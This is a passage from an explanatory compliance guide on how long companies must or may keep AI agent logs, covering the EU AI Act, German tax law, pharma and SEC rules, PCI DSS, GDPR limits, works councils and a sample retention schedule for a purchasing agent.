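| Assigns tasks by availability and forklift permits | Not high-risk | The criteria are neutral and come from the job |
| Assigns shifts by punctuality and supervisors' ratings | High-risk | The system allocates work on the basis of behaviour |
| Rates workers by units per hour | High-risk | The system evaluates performance |
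| Compiles monthly attendance reports without assessing anyone | Exempt | The system only prepares information for a manager |

A purchasing department could easily overlook the case of the freelance technicians because choosing them looks like ordinary purchasing. The draft gives the example of a company that ranks self-employed lawyers from a pool by response time and performance ratings. A technician chosen in the same way may depend on the work much as an employee does.

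The classification of shift planning is less certain than it appears in the table. The European Commission excludes allocation by neutral criteria from one part of the employment category, but another part covers decisions that affect the terms of employment. A significant change to someone's regular working hours is such a decision, even if the agent bases it only on availability. Everyday decisions, such as the time of a lunch break within a shift, don't count. Moving a production order by six days would normally be an everyday decision too, but if the planner regularly moved people from day to night shifts, those moves would be hard to defend as everyday decisions.

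A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a supervisor must approve each plan, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. There are four exceptions for systems with little influence on a decision: those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect deviations in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. None of them applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like performance or reliability.

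#### Combined agents and general-purpose agents

Suppose the purchasing agent reports a late delivery, a planning agent reschedules the production order, and a third agent chooses workers for the new shift based on their past performance. The Commission's draft would treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The purchasing agent's log could then fall under the six-month rule. The company could argue that purchasing is separable, more strongly if the agent only passed on a date and did not influence who worked.

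A company that buys its agent should also read the vendor's advertising. If a vendor presents an agent as suitable for almost any business task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft would class the agent as high-risk. A sentence excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales brochure shows the agent ranking job applicants. Read literally, the draft would impose the deployer's logging duty even on a manufacturer that used the agent only for purchase orders.

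The manufacturer could also become a provider by changing an agent's intended purpose. For example, if it buys a purchasing agent that isn't high-risk and reconfigures it to rate workers, it takes on the provider's obligations, including those in Article 19. A manufacturer that builds an agent for its own use is normally the provider from the start, so it should write down what the agent is for and which uses are not allowed.

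#### Using the log to rate buyers

The purchasing agent's log shows how long each buyer takes to approve a change. An AI system that used these times to rank the buyers would be high-risk, although the purchasing agent itself is not. The draft exempts AI systems that a company uses only to meet a legal duty, such as logging transactions, or only to protect its property. The exemption ends once the company also uses the system to judge its staff. A model that reviews the log for security should therefore not also rank the buyers.

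#### The status of the guidelines

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft.

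Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that disagrees with an example may be right, but it should write down its reasons. Once the final text is out, it should also recheck borderline cases, especially the neutral shift planner.

### When the AI Act's logging duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties, including the ones on logs, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The agent that rates workers is an Annex III use, so the 2027 date applies to it.

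Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. The EU set fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of technical standards, although the delay in those standards was one reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. The logging standard was still unfinished.

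Systems already in use on the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the manufacturer starts using a shift-planning agent in June 2027 and doesn't change its design, Article 26(6) won't apply to it in December. Correcting a typo in the agent's instructions is surely not a significant change. Adding performance ratings to its inputs could well be one, and switching to a new language model is hard to classify. To rely on this exemption, the company can use its stored configurations to show what changed and when.

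### German accounting records and business letters

For the purchasing agent, commercial and tax law matters far more than the AI Act. Each EU country sets its own periods. In Germany, they come from section 257 of the Commercial Code and section 147 of the Fiscal Code, which largely overlap. They apply to a manufacturer as follows:

- Business letters that the company receives, and copies of those it sends: six years.
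- Accounting vouchers, such as invoices: eight years.
- Books, annual accounts, and the instructions needed to understand them: ten years.

Until the end of 2024, the retention period for vouchers was ten years. Old retention schedules may still show that figure, so the company should check the current text of the law before it sets an automatic deletion date.

The periods begin at the end of a calendar year, so a company must keep a letter from January for almost seven years. For letters, this is the year the company received or sent them; for vouchers, the year they were created; for the books, the year of the last entry; and for annual accounts, the year the company completed them.

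| Record | Period | Earliest deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's email of 6 October 2026 | 6 years | After 31 December 2032 |
| Agent's reply on the same day | 6 years | After 31 December 2032 |
| Supplier's invoice from November 2026 | 8 years | After 31 December 2034 |
| Annual accounts for 2026, completed in March 2027 | 10 years | After 31 December 2037 |

Under the Fiscal Code, the retention period also doesn't end while a document matters for a tax that the authorities can still assess, so a long tax audit can postpone these dates.

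A business letter in this sense is any written communication with an outsider about a commercial transaction, including email. The supplier's message that the pump housings will be late is a business letter, and so is the agent's confirmation of the new date, even though a program wrote it. The agent's message asking a buyer for approval isn't a business letter, because it doesn't leave the company.

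The agent log is mostly evidence about these letters. The law sets no retention period for an entry such as "moved the delivery date from 10 to 17 November", because it is neither a letter nor a voucher. But if the content store holds the only surviving copy of the supplier's email, that copy is the regulated record, and the company must keep it until the end of 2032. A hash or summary is not enough, because the company must be able to reproduce the letter. Nor is a printout, because the tax authorities expect companies to keep electronic documents in the form in which they arrived.

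An agent's log is more likely to count as a regulated record when the agent handles invoices. The invoice is the voucher, and the entry in the ERP system is part of the books. A tax auditor must be able to trace each transaction from the voucher to the books and back. If the reason for choosing an account, or the approval of the invoice, appears only in the agent log, the auditor could treat those log entries as part of the accounting records. The company can avoid this by having the agent store that information with the invoice in the ERP system.

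The agent's configuration may have to be kept the longest. German tax auditors expect documentation of how an accounting system works, and this documentation must be kept as long as the records it explains. For an agent that posts invoices, it probably includes the agent's instructions, limits and approval rules. A company that keeps ten years of accounting entries but only the latest version of the instructions could not show how the agent worked when it made the older entries. This duty hardly matters for an agent that only moves delivery dates.

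### Batch records in medicine factories

In the EU, Article 9 of Directive 2017/1572 requires medicine manufacturers to keep batch documentation for one year after the batch expires or five years after the Qualified Person certifies it, whichever is longer. The US rule, 21 CFR 211.180, generally requires them to keep batch records for one year after the expiry date, or for three years after distribution for some over-the-counter medicines that have no expiry date.

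Suppose the Qualified Person certifies a batch on 1 March 2027 and it expires on 1 March 2030. The US rule requires the plant to keep the record until 1 March 2031, one year after expiry. Five years after certification is 1 March 2032, so a plant that supplies both markets has to keep the record until then. If the shelf life were five years, the batch would expire on 1 March 2032, and both rules would require the plant to keep the record until 1 March 2033.

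An audit trail must be kept for as long as the record it belongs to. In the US, 21 CFR Part 11 explicitly requires this for electronic records. In the EU, it follows from the purpose of the rule, because an inspector couldn't rely on a batch record if nobody could still trace its changes.

If an agent changes an entry in the batch record, the audit trail in the MES is the regulated record and the agent log is evidence about it. A seemingly minor technical decision can make the agent log part of the regulated record too. For example, the plant may fill the "reason for change" field with only a run ID, and keep the supplier's message and the rule that allowed the change in the agent log. The agent log then holds the reason that EU rules require, so it must be kept with the batch record until 2032. Storing the full reason in the MES would avoid this.

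Under the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, plants should keep critical data that supports a medicine's marketing authorisation, such as validation data, for as long as the authorisation is in force, which can be decades. This rule could cover the test records for an agent in a critical process, but it would not cover the agent's daily log.

### Broker-dealers under SEC Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep core records such as ledgers and daily records of trades for six years. They must keep many other records, including communications about the firm's business, for three years. Both kinds of records must be easy to access for the first two years.

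If a broker-dealer's agent answers customers by email, the firm must keep both the customers' messages and the agent's answers for three years. Whether the rule also covers an employee's conversation with an agent is less clear. An instruction to place a customer's order may count as a business communication under the rule, but a request to shorten a paragraph probably doesn't. A firm that can't easily separate the two would be safer keeping both for three years.

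The rule also lets firms store electronic records in either write-once storage or a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail and can restore the original after a change. The trail must identify, where applicable, the individual who created, changed or deleted a record. An agent isn't an individual, so the firm should log both the agent and the person it acts for.

None of this applies to the pump manufacturer, even if its shares trade on a US stock exchange, because listing shares doesn't make a company a broker-dealer.

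### Payment-card logs

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard binds merchants and service providers that handle card data. It does so through their contracts with banks and card companies rather than by law. Under Requirement 10.5.1, they must keep audit logs for 12 months, with at least the latest three months available for immediate analysis.

Here the log itself is the regulated record. Suppose the manufacturer sells spare parts online and an agent looks up card payments when customers ask for refunds. The company must log the agent's access to card data and keep those entries for 12 months. If only the agent log records this access, the requirement applies to that log. The purchasing agent has no access to card data, so its entries can follow a different schedule.

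The standard allows a longer period, but it prohibits merchants from storing a card's three- or four-digit security code after a payment has gone through. If a customer writes the code in an email and the agent's software copies that email into the content store, the company violates the standard for as long as the copy exists. The software should remove the code before it stores the text.

### The seven-year claim about Sarbanes-Oxley

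Rule 2-06 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, which implements part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sets a seven-year retention period for accounting firms that audit or review the financial statements of companies under the Commission's supervision. The rule doesn't bind those companies, although the Act is commonly said to make every company keep all its logs for seven years.

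The rule also covers only certain records, far fewer than all logs. The accounting firm must keep its working papers and any other documents that it created, sent or received in connection with the audit and that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. It must keep them for seven years after it concludes the audit or review.

Suppose the external auditor tests 25 payments that the manufacturer's agent handled in 2026 and copies the log entries into her working papers. If her firm concludes the audit on 1 March 2027, it must keep those copies until 1 March 2034. The rule doesn't require the manufacturer to keep the original entries, or any of the other 3.65 million entries in its agent log for that year.

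If a company files with the Commission, its management must keep enough evidence to support its yearly assessment of internal control, but the Commission's rules set no number of years for this. If the agent log is the only proof that a manager approved each payment, the company should keep it at least until the auditor has finished, and preferably long enough to answer questions about earlier years. The Act also made it a crime for anyone to destroy records of any age in order to obstruct a federal investigation. That prohibition doesn't require a company to keep every log in case an investigation begins.

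A company may still choose to keep some logs for seven years. It then has to justify that period by its own needs, because it can't cite Sarbanes-Oxley as a legal duty when a data-protection authority asks why it still has them.

### Minimum periods compared

| Duty | Whom it binds | Records | Minimum period | Period starts | Role of the agent log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6), from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs under their control | 6 months | Not specified; sensibly with each entry | The record itself |
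| German commercial and tax law, letters | Businesses that must keep books | Letters received and copies of those sent | 6 years | End of the year of receipt or sending | Evidence, unless it holds the only copy |
| German commercial and tax law, vouchers | The same businesses | Invoices and other vouchers | 8 years | End of the year in which the voucher came into being | Evidence, unless it holds required details |
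| German commercial and tax law, books | The same businesses | Books, annual accounts and necessary instructions | 10 years | End of the year of the last entry or of completion | Evidence; the configuration may be a record |
| EU Directive 2017/1572 | Medicine manufacturers | Batch documentation | 1 year or 5 years, whichever ends later | Expiry for the 1 year, certification for the 5 | Evidence, unless it holds required details |
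| 21 CFR 211.180 | Medicine manufacturers supplying the US | Batch production, control and distribution records | Usually 1 year | Expiry of the batch | Evidence, unless it holds required details |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Business communications; ledgers and trade records | 3 years; 6 years | When the firm makes or receives the record | The record itself for communications it alone holds |
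| Payment-card standard, requirement 10.5.1 | Merchants and service providers with card data, by contract | Audit logs of the systems involved | 12 months | Each entry | The record itself |
| SEC Regulation S-X, Rule 2-06 | Accounting firms that audit or review companies under SEC supervision | Working papers and related documents | 7 years | End of the audit or review | Neither, except for copies in the auditor's files |

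If several of these duties apply to the same record, the company has to keep it until the last period ends. For instance, a supplier's email that explains a change in a batch record is a business letter in Germany and may also be part of the batch documentation. If the email arrived in October 2026 and the company has to keep the batch documentation until 1 March 2033, it can't delete the email when the six-year period for business letters ends on 31 December 2032.

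## What data-protection law allows

A duty to keep one email until 2033 doesn't justify keeping everything else from the same agent run for as long. For personal data, the upper limit usually comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets no fixed period. The company, as the "controller" (the party that decides why and how to process the data), must derive a retention period from its purpose and be able to defend it.

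### Whose data an agent log contains

Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. "Buyer 07" in an approval entry is personal data even without her name, because the company knows who has that number. In the earlier example, the agent asked for her approval at 09:31:06 and she gave it at 09:52:40, so the log also shows that she took 21 minutes and 34 seconds to respond.

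The log contains the email address and signature of the supplier's sales clerk, along with what she wrote. Her email may also mention people who have never dealt with the manufacturer. If she writes that the housings are late because a named machine operator is in hospital, the content store holds health data about him, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data.

A delivery date alone isn't personal data, but the entry for the date change relates to both the clerk and the head of purchasing because it contains the ID of the clerk's message and names the head of purchasing. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interprets "personal data" broadly. *Pankki S* (2023), its judgment on a bank's access logs, extends the term to information that results from processing someone's data. Opinions count too, so if the model writes in its reasoning that the clerk "often announces delays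 late", that remark is personal data about her.

### From a purpose to a retention period

A controller has to specify its purposes when it collects the data. "Logging" is too vague, because nobody could tell from it which fields the company needs or when it stops needing them. The purchasing agent's records serve several purposes:

| Purpose | Likely legal basis | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
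| Detecting stolen accounts and manipulated emails | Legitimate interest | Accounts, times, message IDs, recipients |
| Checking that date changes followed the rules | Legitimate interest | Old and new dates, rule, approver |
| Keeping business letters | Legal obligation | The letters |
| Keeping the log of a high-risk AI system | Legal obligation, once the AI Act's duties apply | The automatic log |

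To rely on a legitimate interest, the company has to weigh it against the interests of the people recorded in the log. Consent is a poor alternative for employees because they can hardly refuse their employer, and anyone who later withdrew consent would leave a gap in the log. A legal obligation has to come from EU or national law, so a retention policy from an American parent company doesn't count as one.

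For data minimisation, the French data-protection authority (CNIL) recommends in its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) that a log entry identify the user, the time, the type of operation and the record concerned, without duplicating the data in that record. The purchasing agent can still log old and new delivery dates. If it changed the clerk's phone number, however, a reference to the ERP change document would be better than a second copy of both numbers.

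Storage limitation means the company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The company must also secure the log as well as the systems it covers. CNIL recommends storing logs apart from the main system, letting applications add entries but not overwrite old ones, signing entries when they are created, and restricting access to people who strictly need it.

Finally, the accountability duty requires the company to be able to prove that it complies. In *Pankki S*, the CJEU classed the bank's access logs as records of processing activities and as one of the ways a controller demonstrates compliance. A company that deleted all its logs every evening couldn't show which emails its agent had read or why. But the accountability duty doesn't override the other principles, so a company can't use it to justify keeping logs forever.

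### Why "we might need it" sets no period

Almost any record might prove useful one day, and that possibility never ends, so a company can't use it to set a deletion date. The company has to specify what event it expects, who would ask for the record, and how late that request usually comes.

If an agent is allowed to change prices, an error it makes in January 2026 might not be found until an audit in April 2027. That supports keeping log entries about price changes for about 15 months. Entries about delivery dates need a separate justification, because those errors are found much sooner. Neither case justifies keeping a sentence about an operator's hospital stay.

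Companies often cite possible lawsuits as a reason to keep data. Garante Privacy (2024), Italy's data-protection authority, fined the Italian company Selectra 80,000 euros in a case involving a mailbox backup from which a law firm had taken a forensic copy. Selectra kept such backups for three years after people had left, along with logs of access to its email and business software. The authority accepted that a company may need data to defend itself in court, but only for a dispute that already exists or is taking shape.

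CNIL likewise rejects periods based only on how long the authorities could prosecute someone for misusing the data. It recommends the following instead:

| Case | Recommended period for the log |
| --- | --- |
| Most systems | 6 to 12 months |
| Internal control where misuse would seriously harm people | More than a year, usually 3 years at most |
| A legal duty or another specific, documented need | As long as that need requires |
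| The system deletes its own data within 6 months | Keep that data out of the log, use pseudonyms, or purge it automatically |

The recommendation isn't binding. It covers what authorised users do in an application, so it fits the ERP trail better than an agent log, but its reasoning applies to both. Companies outside France can use its ranges as a starting point because the GDPR is the same throughout the EU, although employment law differs between countries.

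### Employee monitoring and works councils

A company can easily use a security log to measure how fast people work. CNIL warns that any use beyond security may be a misuse of the data. It recommends telling users, for example when they log in, what the log contains and how long the company keeps it. The GDPR requires companies to give employees this kind of information about every agent that processes their data.

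Article 26(7) of the AI Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Like the logging duties, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to a system that rates workers, but not to the purchasing agent. When deployers must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks before the processing starts, the Act also requires them to use the provider's documentation.

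In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council a right of co-determination over technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so informing the council isn't enough. The Federal Labour Court has long treated equipment as covered if it is suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, and that includes a log that records the time of buyers' approvals to the second. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, and the works council can ask a court to stop the agent in the meantime.

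It matters whether the employer can access the data. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's objection to ChatGPT because employees used it through their own accounts, where the employer couldn't see what they did. The purchasing agent's log, by contrast, is on the company's own servers, so the employer can access it.

A works agreement could let the security team search the log after an alert, prohibit ranking buyers, and set a deletion date for approval times. It can't authorise what the GDPR forbids. In December 2024, the Court of Justice confirmed in case C-65/23 that works agreements must comply with the GDPR's general principles and that courts may review them fully. The works council also has a right to be informed while the employer is still planning to use AI, so it is best to bring the draft log fields to the first meeting.

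### Italy's 21 days for email metadata

Under Article 4 of the Italian Workers' Statute, employers can use tools that could monitor employees remotely only for certain purposes, such as production needs or protecting company property, and only with a union agreement or a public authorisation. Tools that employees need for their work are exempt. Email is such a tool, but a long record of who wrote to whom may go beyond what email needs to function.

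Under Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 6 giugno 2024* (2024), the exemption covers logs that an employer needs to run the email system and keeps for a few days, as a guide no more than 21. The employer may keep them longer for the same purpose if it can prove that particular conditions require it. General collection of email logs over a longer period needs an agreement or authorisation, because it could amount to indirect monitoring. The authority first proposed seven days with a short extension, described as "7/9 days" in Confindustria's *Operational indications for the management of metadata of employees' e-mail accounts* (2024). It raised the limit after a public consultation.

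The guidance covers logs that mail servers and workstations generate automatically, including addresses, times, message sizes and sometimes subject lines, but not the messages themselves or the technical headers inside them. It isn't binding and creates no new duties, but the underlying law is binding, and violations can lead to fines and even criminal liability. The authority expects employers to check the settings of cloud products and, if necessary, to have the vendor shorten the retention period or anonymise the logs.

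In 2022, the Italian data-protection authority fined the Lazio region 100,000 euros for keeping employees' email metadata for 180 days. Garante Privacy (2025) concerns the Lombardy region, whose service provider kept Microsoft 365 email logs for 90 days and web-browsing logs for 12 months. The region said that the email logs were for technical support and that no employee had access to them. The authority still fined the region 50,000 euros, partly because it had no union agreement when it started keeping the email logs, so restricting access does not remove the need for an agreement.

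### Reconciling 21 days with six months

The AI Act's minimum of six months for high-risk systems seems to contradict the Italian guidance, but the two rules rarely cover the same record:

| Record at the Italian plant | Does the 21-day guidance apply? | Does the six-month minimum apply? | What the company can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail server log of the buyers' accounts | Yes | No | Delete it after 21 days or less |
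| Purchasing agent's log | Not directly | No, because the agent isn't high-risk | Derive a period from its purposes |
| High-risk shift planner's log, with no email data | No | Yes, from December 2027 | Keep it for at least six months |
| The same log, with senders, recipients and times from employees' mail | Its reasoning applies | Yes, from December 2027 | Remove the email data or get an agreement that covers it |

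A program that assigns shifts by punctuality can monitor workers whether or not it reads email, so Article 4 would probably require an agreement or authorisation for the case in the table's third row anyway. The employer can negotiate the six months at the same time.

The purchasing agent's own log could also become an email log by accident. If it copied the sender, recipient and subject of every message in a search result, the company would still have most of the server log's information after deleting that log at 21 days. Recording message IDs instead would let an investigator find the emails without creating a second list of who wrote to whom.

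A real conflict remains if a high-risk agent needs employees' email metadata and the employer can't obtain an agreement or an authorisation. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, so an employer could argue that Italian law does and delete the log after 21 days. However, the Workers' Statute doesn't set a number of days and the guidance isn't binding, so neither is likely to replace the six-month minimum. Deleting the log early also wouldn't make the monitoring lawful. The employer shouldn't use the agent for that task until it has the agreement or authorisation.

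### Access requests and the *Pankki S* judgment

Anyone whose data a company processes can ask for a copy of it, and for information such as the purposes, the recipients and the planned retention period. In *Pankki S*, a man who had worked for a Finnish bank and was also its customer had learned that colleagues looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. He asked who had looked at it, when and why. The bank explained that its internal auditors had been checking a possible conflict of interest, but refused to name them.

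The CJEU held that a person whose data had been consulted had a right to the dates and purposes of the consultations. A log shows how often someone consulted the data, which helps the person judge whether the stated purpose is plausible. He had no general right to the employees' names, because employees who act on their employer's instructions are not "recipients" of the data and the log contains their personal data too. A company has to disclose their names only if the person can't effectively exercise his rights without them, and it must take the employees' rights into account.

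Nobody has tested this reasoning on an AI agent. Software that reads an email is still processing it, so the dates and purposes should be available in the same way. Employees' names are withheld to protect their privacy, a reason that hardly applies to an agent logged as "purchasing agent 01".

### A request from the supplier's clerk

On 1 February 2027, the supplier's clerk asks the manufacturer what it has done with her email of 6 October and demands that it delete everything about her. The manufacturer has one month to answer, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. It first confirms that the request came from her and pauses automatic deletion of her records. Then it searches the mailbox, the content store and the log for her address and the IDs of her messages.

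| Record | Answer to the access request | Answer to the erasure request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her email in the mailbox | Copy | Refused until the end of 2032, because it is a business letter |
| Second copy in the content store | Mentioned, no further copy needed | Deleted, unless a current investigation needs it |
| Log entries for each reading | Dates and purposes | Deleted when their justified period ends |
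| Model's remark that she "often announces delays late" | Copy | Deleted, unless a specific need remains |
| Names of buyers who opened the email | Normally withheld | Separate data about the buyers |
| Delivery date in the ERP system | Not data about her | Unchanged |

The search by message ID may show that the agent read her email more times than the company expects. If another run opened it while looking for earlier correspondence, the company should tell her about that too. It should probably also tell her about any search that gave the model a preview of her message.

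The company must also name outside recipients. In an earlier case, *Österreichische Post*, the CJEU held that people can ask for specific recipients, not just categories. If the agent sent her email to a model vendor, the answer should name the vendor. When the company deletes its own copy, it must tell the vendor to delete any remaining copy, or explain why that is impossible.

Two exceptions to the right to erasure matter most for logs. The first covers data the company needs to meet a legal obligation, such as the German duty to keep business letters. The second covers data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the manufacturer is demanding compensation for the late housings, the second exception lets it keep the log entries about the new date until the dispute ends, but not every email the clerk has sent.

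She can also object to the logging for reasons specific to her situation. The company then has to stop, unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh hers or needs the data for legal claims. If her employer accuses her of confirming the wrong date, she can ask the manufacturer to keep an entry it was about to delete, because she needs it to defend herself. The deletion software therefore needs a way to exempt single records.

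### Deleting from a log that must not change

Removing the clerk's name from an entry in a hash chain would look like tampering. This can be avoided by leaving her name out of the chain from the start. The entry holds a pointer to the email and the email's fingerprint, while the email itself is in the content store and can be deleted without changing any hash in the chain.

The fingerprint itself needs protection, because someone could test guesses against it. The software can generate a long random number r for each email m and log this value:

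c = H(r || m)

The company stores r with the email. While both exist, an auditor can recalculate c and confirm that the email is unchanged. When the company deletes both, c remains in the chain, but without r nobody can use it to test a guess at the email's contents. The company can then no longer prove that an email the supplier later produces is the one the agent read.

A company can also encrypt each stored item with a separate key and later destroy the key, including every backup of it. This helps when the encrypted copy is in write-once storage and can't be deleted yet. If the agent runs 400 times a day and stores three items per run, the company needs 438,000 keys a year, which take up about 14 megabytes at 32 bytes each. A key per item works better than a key per person, because one email can mention several people. The encrypted copy still exists after the key is destroyed, so deletion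 is preferable wherever the storage allows it.

Pseudonyms protect the people who have to remain in the chain. The log can refer to "buyer 07" while a separate table links that number to the buyer's name. Deleting her row helps only if no other record reveals who she is. If the ERP trail shows that she approved the same order at 09:52:40 under her own name, anyone with access to both records can re-identify her.

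Adding a later entry such as "deleted on request" isn't enough if the original text stays readable. In a similar Belgian case involving paper records, a man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them legible. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) summarises the opinion of Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the CJEU. In her view, if the national court finds that he has a right to erasure, the church must obscure the identifying details but may keep the date and place of the baptism if they no longer identify him. The opinion isn't binding, but an agent log could likewise keep the order number and new date without the clerk's details.

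Eventually the company also has to delete the chain entries. It can start a new chain every month, with the previous month's final hash as the starting value. When a month's retention period ends, the company deletes that month's entries and keeps only their final hash, so the later months remain verifiable. Because each chain is deleted as a whole, records with different retention periods need separate chains. In write-once storage, the lock must not last longer than the retention period.

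### Is a hash still personal data?

EU data-protection authorities reject the claim, sometimes made by vendors, that a log is outside the GDPR because it contains only hashes. Their 2014 joint opinion on anonymisation already classed hashing as a form of pseudonymisation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the body that issued that opinion, took a similar line in its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. Hashed email addresses are easy to identify by guessing. If the manufacturer has 300 supplier contacts, a program can hash all 300 addresses in a fraction of a second and check which result matches the log.

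A secret key or random number prevents outsiders from doing this, but the company can still make the match as long as it has that key or number. Even an unbreakable hash of an email doesn't make the log entry anonymous if the entry also contains the message ID, because the ID leads to the clerk's email in the mailbox. In the example, that link can exist until the end of 2032.

Recent case law partly supports the vendors. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU banking authority sent comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under the ruling the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no means reasonably likely to identify the people. The EDPB's draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation follow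 the same approach.

For the manufacturer, hashes and pseudonyms in its log are usually personal data because it has the mailbox and the staff list. The same goes for a vendor that stores the log on its behalf, since the law treats such a processor like the controller here. If an external auditor receives only one final hash for 10,000 entries, that hash is almost certainly not personal data for her, because she could learn nothing about the clerk from it.

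Once the company has deleted the email, the random number, the message ID and every other link, the remaining hash may no longer be personal data for anyone. No court appears to have ruled on this for an agent log. The company should be able to show what it deleted and why nobody could reasonably restore a link.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

As of late November 2026, none of the proposed GDPR amendments had become law. They come in two packages, both separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force.

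One proposed change would exempt more companies from keeping a full register of their processing activities. Entrevue's *European Union* reports that the European Parliament approved it on 24 November and that the Council, which represents the member states, still had to approve it formally. It would cover companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and either annual turnover of up to 200 million euros or a balance sheet total of up to 172 million. The example manufacturer could well qualify, but Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) notes that obligations remain for high-risk processing. Even without the register, which only lists what a company does with data, the manufacturer would still have to justify its logs and answer the clerk's request.

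The other package would change the GDPR more deeply. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations can't begin until Parliament has adopted its own. The Council's text would add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. According to Lewis Silkin, the definition of personal data would stay the same. But the privacy organisation noyb thinks pseudonyms such as user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. A company that redesigned its log now based on either reading would be relying on a draft.

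The Council also wants to presume a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. That might make it easier to justify letting the agent read emails, but it wouldn't determine how long the log may be kept.

Proposed changes could make access requests harder for employees. netzpolitik.org's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the changes to four past workplace cases. In one, Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's algorithms treated them. The researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, argue that employers could refuse such a request because the worker wanted evidence for a dispute. The Council's version may give employers narrower grounds for refusal. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the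 company.

### How US law differs

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Employers can usually monitor their own business systems, especially if employees have agreed to a written policy, though some states, including New York, require notice. A private US company without a special legal duty therefore often has more freedom to keep an agent log than one subject to the GDPR. Deleting too much may be its larger legal risk, because courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit.

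California's privacy law comes closest to the EU rules. It covers employees and business contacts of companies above certain size thresholds. These companies must disclose how long they keep each category of personal information, or how they determine the period, and may not keep it longer than reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose. The Federal Trade Commission has also treated excessive retention as an unfair practice, for example in its 2024 case against the software company Blackbaud, which had kept former customers' data for years before a breach. If the EU manufacturer stores its log on an American server, the GDPR still applies, including its rules on transferring data abroad.

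## Writing and running a retention schedule

To comply with retention and privacy laws, companies keep a retention schedule, a table with one line for each class of record that states how long they keep it and why. An agent log needs several lines because a single run produces both business letters that the law requires companies to keep for years and model reasoning that hardly anyone will want after three months.

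### From an inventory to a deletion date

1. List every copy of the log. The supplier's email of 6 October may be in the mailbox, the content store, an engineer's monitoring system, the model vendor's logs and last night's backup. Jakubowski (2026), in *AI Security And Access Controls*, also warns of "shadow storage" in notebooks and agent memory. To find such copies, a tester can send the agent an email containing a made-up word and search every system for it.
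2. Divide the copies into classes. A class holds records that serve the same purpose and can expire together.
3. Give each class a purpose and an owner. The owner should be someone who would notice if the records were missing.
4. Take the longest legal duty that applies. If there is none, take the longest need that somebody can document.
5. Check the result against the privacy limit. If the company chose the period itself and the purpose doesn't support it, the company has to shorten it or take out the personal data.
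6. Set the period and the event that starts it, such as the end of the calendar year for a business letter.
7. Let software do the deleting. People forget, and they hesitate to delete anything that might be useful.
8. Keep proof of each deletion.

### The purchasing agent's schedule

Assume that the manufacturer is in Germany and that its agent still does nothing except move dates and write to suppliers. A reasonable schedule would be:

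| Class | Purpose | Owner | Period and start | Duty or choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers' emails and the agent's replies, in the mail archive | Keeping business letters | Head of finance | 6 years from the end of the calendar year | Legal duty |
| Action metadata, including blocked attempts | Checking and explaining changes | Head of purchasing | 12 months from the end of the month | Choice |
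| Approvals | Showing who allowed an exception | Head of purchasing | 12 months from the end of the month | Choice |
| Prompts, tool responses and email copies, in the content store | Investigating incidents | Security team | 180 days from the run | Choice |
| Model reasoning | Finding faults in the agent | Agent's engineer | 90 days from the run | Choice |
| Security events, such as logins | Finding stolen accounts | Security team | 12 months from the event | Choice |
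| Mandates and agent configurations | Explaining older entries | Agent's engineer | Until the last entry that refers to them expires | Choice |

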